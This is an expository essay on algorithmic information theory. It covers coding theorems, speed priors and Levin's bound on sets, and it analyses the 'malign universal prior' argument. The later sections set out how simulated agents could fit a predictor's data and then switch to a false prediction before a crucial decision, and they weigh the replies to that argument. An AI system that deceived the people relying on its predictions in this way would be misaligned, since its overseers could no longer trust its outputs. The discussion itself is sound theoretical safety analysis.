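### Ordinary deterministic programs

A deterministic program can't flip coins, and trying every sequence of flips may take exponential time. If a fast randomised algorithm outputs the same n-bit string almost every time, one would expect some short deterministic program to output that string quickly too, but nobody has proved this.

In *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds* (2026), Hu, Lu and Oliveira showed why this is hard to prove. They proved that EXP ≠ BPP is equivalent to the weak statement that, for infinitely many n, such strings have Kt complexity below n by an amount that grows faster than log n. EXP ≠ BPP is the unproved conjecture that some problem solvable in exponential time has no polynomial-time randomised algorithm.

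The easy direction of the proof shows that the weak statement implies EXP ≠ BPP. There are too few short programs for every n-bit string to have one, so some n-bit string has a cost of at least n. An exponential-time algorithm can find the first such string by running every program with a cost below n. If EXP were equal to BPP, a fast randomised algorithm could compute each bit of this string, and so output the whole string almost every time. The weak statement would then give the string a cost below n for infinitely many n, contradicting the way it was chosen. For the other direction, Hu and colleagues used the assumed hard problem to build pseudorandom generators that replace the coin flips.

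The table compares upper bounds on the complexity of a string that a fast algorithm outputs with probability 2^(-1000). It omits small terms, including those that grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

| Kind of program | What counts as cost | Guaranteed cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no time limit | length | 1,000 | proved |
| Fast, with shared random bits | length | 1,000 | proved |
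| Randomised | length + log2(time) | 2,000 | proved |
| Randomised | length + log2(time) | 1,000 | proved under a hardness assumption |
| Deterministic, polynomial time limit | length | 1,000 | proved under a hardness assumption |
| Deterministic | length + log2(time) | 1,000 | proved under a hardness assumption |

### What secure cryptography rules out

The proof by Lu and colleagues also gives a fast algorithm that finds the description of x when given x. They showed that no such algorithm can reduce the factor of 2 if there are pseudorandom generators so secure that no attack is much faster than trying every seed.

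Suppose a generator turns 500-bit seeds into 1,000-bit strings, and a fast algorithm could compress each of these strings into a description whose length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its decoding time is 750 instead of 1,000. Many of the descriptions must have nearly 500 bits, which leaves about 250 for the logarithm of the decoding time. We could then test any 1,000-bit string by compressing it, decompressing the result for up to 2^250 steps, and checking whether we get the original string back. Many of the generator's outputs would pass, but almost no truly random strings would, because few have descriptions that short. The test would break the generator in about 2^250 steps, far fewer than the 2^500 needed to try every seed.

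The seed and the generator's code still form a short, fast program for the generator's output. Secure cryptography makes this program hard to find but doesn't reduce the program's share of the weight.

Cryptography does rule out some coding theorems for a string x given another string y. Suppose f is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, and let y be f(x) for a random x. Then y determines x, so the conditional probability of x given y is 1. A coding theorem would provide a fast program, only a small multiple of log n bits long, that computes x from y. There are so few programs of that length that we could quickly try them all and check each result by applying f. We could then invert f, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way.

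Hirahara and colleagues proved that one-way functions are the only obstacle in a typical case. They studied the conditional coding theorem for randomised programs with a polynomial time limit. The theorem fails if one-way functions exist, and otherwise, for infinitely many lengths, it holds for most pairs of strings that a fast algorithm samples. This version uses the classical conditional probability, for which Vitányi had already found discrepancies of order log n without any time limit.

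### The speed prior

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the universal prior gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction*, by contrast, argues that if large quantum computers are possible, the universe performs far more computation than a realistic simulation would seem to need. There would then be no sign that the laws of physics have longer descriptions in order to save time.

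Schmidhuber's alternative, the speed prior, uses an algorithm that works in phases. Phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i - length of p) steps. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps first finishes in phase 20, where it gets 2^10 = 1,024 steps. A program that finishes in phase i adds 2^(-i) × 2^(-length) to the weight of its output, so this one adds 2^(-20) × 2^(-10) = 2^(-30) in phase 20. It also finishes in every later phase, but those contributions only double the total.

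Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that the speed prior of x equals, up to a constant factor, the sum over all programs for x of

2^(-2 × length) / time

A program's length now counts twice, which helps the tally program. In the earlier example, the cluster's combined weight is about 2^97 × 2^(-2200)/t = 2^(-2103)/t. The tally program's weight is 2^(-2100)/(2^100 × t) = 2^(-2200)/t, or about 2^(-97) of the cluster's. Adding a bit to the setting halves both weights, so this fraction no longer falls as the setting gets longer. But if the programs in the cluster shared no instructions, the tally program would have to run all 2^1100 strings of their length, and its share would be far smaller.

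Filan and colleagues also proposed a variant that counts length only once, giving each program the weight 2^(-length)/time, as in the first table. Under this variant, the strings that no program can produce within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

Filan and colleagues proved that the variant predicts well if a fast algorithm can estimate the source's probabilities up to a constant factor. On deterministic data, the number of errors grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of symbols. Solomonoff's bound for M doesn't grow, but this one does because the true program loses weight as it runs. If the program needs n² steps to produce n symbols, then after a million symbols its weight has fallen by a factor of 10^12, or about 40 bits.

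Filan and colleagues proved the same bound for Schmidhuber's original version only when the data are deterministic. The original version counts a program's length twice. A program that copies n random coin flips has at least n bits, so its weight is at most 2^(-2n), while the flips have probability 2^(-n). The original version therefore doesn't dominate even the fair-coin distribution, and Filan and colleagues left open how well it predicts random data.

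Unlike M, both versions are computable, though not in polynomial time. Schmidhuber's version takes at most exponential time to compute, and the variant takes at most doubly exponential time. For sequences that a polynomial-time program can produce, these bounds fall to polynomial time for Schmidhuber's version and exponential time for the variant.

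## Can many cooperating programs outweigh the shortest one?

Programs cooperate here when they add weight to the same string. They need not interact or share code. Suppose a string x has one very short program, while a string y has a great many programs, all of them longer. Together, y's programs can give it more weight than x has, but only if the shortest of them isn't too long.

The limit follows from the coding theorem. If y has at least as much combined weight as x, then -log2 m(y) is at most -log2 m(x), which is at most K(x). K(y) exceeds -log2 m(y) by at most the machine constant c. Therefore

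if m(y) ≥ m(x), then K(y) ≤ K(x) + c

If y's shortest program is more than c bits longer than x's, y's other programs can't raise its total weight to match x's, because y can't have enough of them.

### What a quadrillion programs are worth

Doubling the number of equally long programs adds as much weight as making one program one bit shorter. A quadrillion (10^15) programs of equal length therefore have the same total weight as one program that is log2(10^15), or about 50, bits shorter. Suppose a string x gets nearly all its weight from one 1,000-bit program. If a quadrillion programs of 1,049 bits each output another string y, they give y almost twice as much weight as x.

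If c is 20, y must also have a program of at most 1,020 bits, so none of the quadrillion programs can be y's shortest. If c is 200, the theorem guarantees only that y has a program of at most about 1,200 bits. The quadrillion programs are shorter than that, so they could all be tied as y's shortest, and y would then outweigh x solely because it has more programs. On a simple machine such as binary lambda calculus, c is probably several hundred bits, so the theorem allows groups far larger than a quadrillion.

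The limit is weaker for growing sequences, because the allowance increases with program length. By the branch-numbering argument, if M(y) ≥ M(x), then Km(y) is at most about Km(x) + 2 log2 Km(x), plus a constant. The logarithmic term is 20 bits if x's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, and 46 bits if it is a megabyte long.

### A short program that runs the whole group

When a group is very large, the short program that the theorem guarantees for y may be the indexing program, which finds y by running the whole group. If the members had output a different string, the same codeword would have identified that string instead.

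The short program's output therefore depends on what the group does. The theorem limits the length of y's shortest program but not what it contains. That program might be an elegant formula for y or a simulation of every member of the group, so the theorem doesn't show that short programs exclude any undesirable kind of computation.

### Programs with one aim and different outputs

The programs in a group might also output different strings that serve the same purpose. For example, someone who bets that a 1,000-bit record will contain more 1s than 0s wins with any of nearly 2^999 strings. Let D be a finite set of strings that serve the same purpose, and let m(D) be the sum of their weights. If the coding theorem held for sets, D would always contain a string with a program of about -log2 m(D) bits.

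A set of strings can have a large combined weight even if each member has very little. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin, 2012) gives the example of all n-bit strings whose complexity is close to n. For n = 1,000, a random 1,000-bit string almost certainly belongs to this set, so the set's combined weight is large, but each member has a weight of only about 2^(-1000).

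Levin (2014) points out in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* that the simplest explanation of some observations may have more weight than any other single explanation but still very little compared with all the complicated ones together. This possibility threatens Occam's razor, but Levin proved that it happens only for a peculiar kind of set.

Let H be the infinite sequence that records, for every program, whether it halts. The information that D has about H is

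I(D:H) = K(D) - K(D|H)

where K(D) is the length of the shortest program that lists D's members and stops, and K(D|H) is the length of the shortest program that does so with access to H. A set is exotic if this difference is large. Levin's theorem states that some member x of D satisfies

K(x) ≤ -log2 m(D) + I(D:H)

apart from terms that grow only logarithmically. The table applies it to four sets of 1,000-bit strings, leaving out those terms. The second and third rows follow constructions in Levin's paper.

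| Set | Combined weight | Heaviest member | Information about H |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings | close to 1 | close to 1 | none |
| All incompressible strings | close to 1 | 2^(-1000) | 1,000 bits |
| Incompressible strings that begin with a given random 600 bits | 2^(-600) | 2^(-1000) | 400 bits |
| 1,024 strings chosen at random | 2^(-990) | 2^(-990) | none |

In the first row, the heaviest member is a very regular string, such as a thousand zeros. In the last row, one of the 1,024 random strings can probably be compressed by about ten bits, which brings its weight close to that of the whole set.

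The set of all incompressible strings is easy to define in words, but no short program can list it. To exclude a string, a program would have to find a shorter description of it, and would also have to determine when to stop searching. I(D:H) is small when a short program can check the purpose. For example, if a 100-bit program lists the set D of all strings with more 1s than 0s, then K(D) is at most 100, so I(D:H) is too.

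Random processes don't produce exotic sets either, except with tiny probability. Epstein (2023), in *The Outlier Theorem Revisited*, uses the fact that data from a computable source μ have more than n bits of information about H with probability at most about 2^(K(μ) - n). For a source with a 50-bit description, the probability of getting more than 100 bits about H is at most about 2^(-50). Levin holds that no natural process can produce exotic sets at all. Mathematics alone can't establish this because it is a thesis about the physical world, similar to the Church–Turing thesis that no physical process computes more than a Turing machine can.

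### Finding the heavy member

Levin credits the central idea to Samuel Epstein, who co-wrote an earlier version, *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011). Muchnik and colleagues later turned the proof into a game.

Alice gradually assigns weights to strings, up to a total of 1. Bob marks some strings, aiming for every set whose weight reaches 2^(-100) to contain a marked one. He may miss some sets, as long as their total probability is very small under a given simple distribution over sets.

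Bob can mark strings at random. Whenever Alice adds weight w to a string, he marks that string with probability 20 × 2^100 × w, or with certainty if this number exceeds 1. Once a set's total weight reaches 2^(-100), the chance that he has marked none of its members is at most e^(-20), or about two in a billion. Alice's weights add up to at most 1, so on average he marks no more than 20 × 2^100 strings, and about 105 bits are enough to identify any of them.

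In a finite game, if a random strategy has some chance of winning against everything Alice might do, then Bob has a deterministic strategy that always wins. An algorithm can find this strategy and play it against the real weights as its estimates of them rise. Each marked string then has a short program containing the rules of the game and the string's number.

The sets that Bob misses have a tiny total probability, so each has a much shorter description than a typical set from the same distribution. Every typical set with enough weight therefore contains a marked string. Kolmogorov called an object stochastic if it is typical of some simple distribution. Levin completed the argument by showing that every non-stochastic object has a lot of information about H.

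The heaviest member's weight is close to the set's in a looser sense than in the coding theorem. If D weighs more than 2^(-k), the bound in Muchnik and colleagues includes K(k), the length of the shortest program for the number k. For k = 1,000, K(k) can be about 20 bits, so even in a non-exotic set, the heaviest member may supply only a millionth of the weight, before allowing for the constants.

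*On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets* (Epstein, 2019) extends the theorem to growing sequences, with M and Km in place of m and K. Suppose we know the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, each identified by a number. Coin flips would give the same answers with probability 2^(-100). The extended theorem implies that, unless the list of questions and answers is exotic, some program of about 100 bits answers every possible question and agrees with all 100 known answers. This holds even if the questions' numbers are so long that listing them would take thousands of bits.

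For infinite sequences, the answer depends on the kind of condition the sequence must meet. Some conditions, such as "a thousand 1s in a row appear somewhere", are certain to hold once a suitable beginning has appeared. If coin flips meet such a condition with probability 2^(-k), and the condition isn't exotic, a program of about k bits prints a sequence that meets it. This can fail for conditions that must hold at every point in the sequence. In a 2023 paper, Epstein reports that coin flips meet some of these conditions with positive probability, although no program prints a sequence that does. These conditions have only finite information about H, so that information doesn't explain why no program can meet them.

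### Simulated agents

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a blog post that intelligent beings inside programs might control part of the universal prior. He imagined a short program that specifies simple laws of physics and a starting state, then simulates the resulting universe for an enormous time. Life might evolve there, become intelligent and spread. The program also needs a rule for reading its output from the simulation, such as "record the state of this cell at regular intervals". Beings who understood their own physics could guess which places such a rule might read and arrange those places to spell out a message.

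The beings would have a motive if people in another universe used the universal prior to make important decisions. Suppose those people use it to predict the data from a camera. The beings could work out what the camera will record and output exactly that, so their program keeps fitting the data and retains its weight. Just before a crucial decision, they could switch to a false prediction that leads the people to act as the beings wish.

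Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, estimates how long such a program might be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule. The rule takes six bytes in the most compact programming language Xu considers. An eight-by-eight starting pattern takes eight bytes, and a rule for reading the output takes perhaps two. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

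Nobody knows whether a pattern that small can lead to intelligent life. The total also depends on the machine, since the longest version of the rule on Xu's list takes 96 bytes and the shortest takes six, a difference of 720 bits. Xu uses the shortest, arguing that the beings would concentrate on people whose machine makes the beings' universe simple.

Xu compares the 16 bytes with the observations the people would have collected before an important decision, perhaps a megabyte. Xu concludes that any program that fits these observations must be at least a million bytes long, which would leave plenty of room to specify a universe with agents. This doesn't follow, because a megabyte of data can have a short program. If some of the data is pure noise, every program that fits the data has to include it, with or without agents. The relevant comparison is between the shortest program with agents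 and the shortest one without.

### How the agents could save bits

An ordinary program for the camera's data might simulate our universe and then point to the camera. Let u be the number of bits needed to specify our universe's laws and starting state, and p the number needed for the pointer. The pointer must pick out one camera among all the places from which a program could read data, so p may be large.

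The agents' program needs a bits for their universe and r bits for the rule that reads its output. The agents must also choose which data to imitate, and covering many possible targets divides their influence among them. But they can ignore any data that nobody uses for an important decision. Christiano gave the example that one string in a quadrillion might be worth influencing. The agents then have a quadrillion times fewer targets, so choosing this camera costs them only p - 50 bits. Their program is shorter than the ordinary one if

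a + r < u + 50

The 50 bits come from the same calculation as the value of a quadrillion cooperating programs, but here a single program gets the whole benefit. Xu's figures suggest a slightly smaller saving, 30 to 40 bits in total. Xu supposes that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that favours the agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important.

The limit on groups rules out one version of the argument. Suppose every program with agents were 1,000 bits longer than the ordinary program. Matching the ordinary program's weight would take about 2^1000 of them with the same output, and that output would then also have a single program not much longer than the ordinary one. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on the number of programs, however. He argues that one program with agents may be short enough to compete by itself, and the coding theorem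 doesn't determine whether short programs contain agents.

The agents might not care which false string people see, as long as it leads people to the decision the agents want. If a short program can list all the strings that lead to this decision, the set isn't exotic, and one of its members has nearly as much weight as the whole set. The set of all 1,000-bit strings that some simulated agent would choose to output is easy to define in words, but no algorithm can decide which strings belong to it. This set might be exotic, though Levin's theorem still applies to it.

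### Why the constants decide

An early objection was that the agents' program must be longer than the ordinary one, because it has to describe both the true data and a plan to deceive. Christiano and Xu reply that the program contains only the laws of a simple universe, and that the plan arises when the program simulates that universe, just as human plans arose from the laws of our own.

Another critic argued that if some data are especially important, there should be a simple reason, and an ordinary program could use that reason to find the camera, saving the same 50 bits without simulating any agents. Christiano answered that a robot's camera is more important than other places on Earth but no simpler. He said an ordinary program would have to specify what makes predictions important, including the version of the universal prior that people use, whereas agents can work this out for themselves.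 He conceded that an ordinary program might still do this in fewer bits, and said the answer depends entirely on the additive constants.

Those constants depend on the reference machine. A reference machine that added 100 bits to the description of every Game of Life universe would cancel Xu's savings, and an equally legitimate one could make the same descriptions 100 bits shorter. The coding theorem's own constant may be several hundred bits, so the theorem can't settle a comparison in which the difference is 50 bits.

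Another objection is that agents in a simulated universe may not know the rule that turns their actions into output. In one formal model of the prior, they can't learn it, because the instructions for writing output are independent of those that run the universe. With 80 output instructions and three options for each, the probability of guessing them all correctly is 3^(-80), or about 127 bits. Christiano replied that the agents don't need to guess every instruction, since they can prepare signals for many different rules at once. An ordinary program also needs a suitable rule, and he thought far more rules would pick up a deliberate signal than would happen to record one particular camera.

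Agents with opposite aims might cancel one another out. Xu replies that the simplest universe with agents may have far more weight than the others, because weight falls exponentially with program length. Even if 100 universes had equal weight, the agents in each could act with a probability of 1%, and they would rarely interfere with one another. This would reduce each universe's influence by a factor of 100, which is less than seven bits.

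Even if the agents' programs begin with 2^50 times the weight of the ordinary program, they can make the weighted majority wrong at most about 50 times, as with majority votes among hypotheses. But this limits only the number of errors, and the agents can save those errors for the decisions that matter most.

### Replies since 2024

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the agents live in computable universes, while the universal prior is uncomputable. They can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can study computable approximations, but any practical approximation has to cut off or penalise slow programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of other simulations is extremely slow.

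The agents also face a timing problem. To see how people will use an approximation, they would have to simulate those people running many programs, including the one that computes the agents' own universe. A simulation of one's own universe always runs more slowly than the universe itself. By the time the simulation showed people reading the output, that moment would be far in the agents' past, and they could no longer change what was read.

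Commenters replied that the agents could predict this moment by reasoning instead of simulating every step. One noted that an approximation with too little computing power gives the agents' programs no weight, because none of them finishes in time. With enough power, the programs finish and influence the approximation. On this view, the objection shows that weak approximations avoid the agents' influence, but it doesn't show that the agents have little weight in the prior itself.

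In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) partly gives up the view that if the universal prior gives weight to the possibility of living in a simulation, then so should we. The prior doesn't assume that a predictor is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It treats data from the inside of a star as a serious alternative to data from a robot's camera, so the ordinary program needs bits to point to a place with intelligent life. The agents need fewer bits for this because they care only about places where someone makes decisions.

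Wyeth quotes a reply from Wei Dai, who argued that an advanced civilisation could run a trillion simulations of our universe, each with about as much weight as the original, so that together they would easily outweigh it. A trillion programs of equal weight do together weigh as much as one program about 40 bits shorter. But each of these programs consists of the same description of the civilisation's universe, followed by a pointer to one of the simulations. The pointers are self-delimiting, so their weights add up to at most 1, and programs of this form together weigh no more than the description alone, however many simulations the civilisation runs.

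If the trillion pointers are equally long, each has at least 40 bits. So if the two universes are equally simple, Dai's assumption that each simulation weighs as much as the original requires the ordinary program's pointer to be at least about 40 bits long too. That length is plausible for a pointer to a single planet or camera. The simulations can gain at most as many bits as that pointer contains, however many simulations there are.

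Wyeth also argues that people would eventually learn that they aren't in a simulation of this kind. The agents' program has to specify when they intervene, which takes few bits only for moments with short descriptions. Such moments become rare, since fewer than 2^20 have descriptions under 20 bits, or at most about one in a million of the first trillion moments. Each time a likely moment passes without an intervention, the programs that predicted one then lose their weight. But the process is slow, and Wyeth accepts that the fear of intervention could affect predictions for many years.

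Wyeth lists several more obstacles. The agents' universe must be simple and produce life early, because a pointer to a very late time may need many bits. It must also have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about events in other universes. Wyeth guesses that agents don't control the universal prior in practice.

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) argues that Christiano's reasoning depends little on the universal prior and can be replaced by a more general argument about whether one might be living in a simulation. If so, a better estimate of c wouldn't settle the dispute, because the same worry would arise for people who had never heard of the universal prior.

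### Penalising length more heavily

*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* examines a proposal to reduce the agents' influence by giving each program a weight proportional to 2^(-length/T), where T is called the temperature, by analogy with physics. The universal prior has T = 1, and a lower temperature reduces a program's weight more for each additional bit. Suppose a program that models the world faithfully needs one more bit to include an agent's goal. The version with the goal has half the weight of the faithful one at T = 1, and 1/1,024 of its weight at T = 1/10.

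The proposal works only if the programs with agents are longer than the ordinary ones. Christiano argues that they may be shorter, in which case a lower temperature increases their relative weight. If the agents' program is 20 bits shorter than the ordinary one, it has about a million times the ordinary program's weight at T = 1 and about a trillion times at T = 1/2.

A lower temperature also penalises every large cluster of programs, including harmless ones such as equivalent descriptions of a physical law in different gauges. If 2^k equally long programs for a string have the same combined weight as a single program at T = 1, then at a lower temperature their combined weight is smaller than the single program's by k × (1/T - 1) bits.

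But an indexing program can replace the cluster. It is at most c bits longer than the single program, so its loss is at most c/T bits, regardless of the cluster's size. The table gives both losses for c = 200.

| T | Loss for 2^50 programs | Loss for 2^1000 programs | Loss for the indexing program, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 200 bits |
| 1/2 | 50 bits | 1,000 bits | 400 bits |
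| 1/10 | 450 bits | 9,000 bits | 2,000 bits |

The indexing program is certain to outweigh the cluster once k exceeds c/(1 - T), which is 400 at T = 1/2. A very large group of agents' programs would therefore keep much of its influence through one short program that runs them all. The same calculation applies to a change of machine. A compiler of g bits reduces a program's weight by a factor of 2^(g/T), so the choice of machine matters more as the temperature falls.

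Lowering T also makes learning harder. If a true hypothesis is 100 bits longer than a false one, it takes 100 bits of evidence to make their weights equal at T = 1, but 200 bits at T = 1/2.

The results also depend on which bits count as part of a program. If a machine ignores the last bit of its input, we can count 100000 and 100001 as two programs or as one program, 10000, followed by an unused bit. At T = 1, the two programs together weigh 2 × 2^(-6) = 2^(-5), the same as the single program. At T = 1/2, they weigh 2 × 2^(-12) = 2^(-11), while the single program weighs 2^(-10), twice as much.

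The effect can be very large for noisy data. If a program copies 1,000 coin flips from its input, the flips get a probability of 2^(-1000) when we count them as random data, but a weight of 2^(-2000) at T = 1/2 when we count them as part of the program. A rival hypothesis that compresses the flips by 100 bits therefore gains a factor of 2^100 under the first convention and 2^200 under the second, although the machine does the same computation either way.
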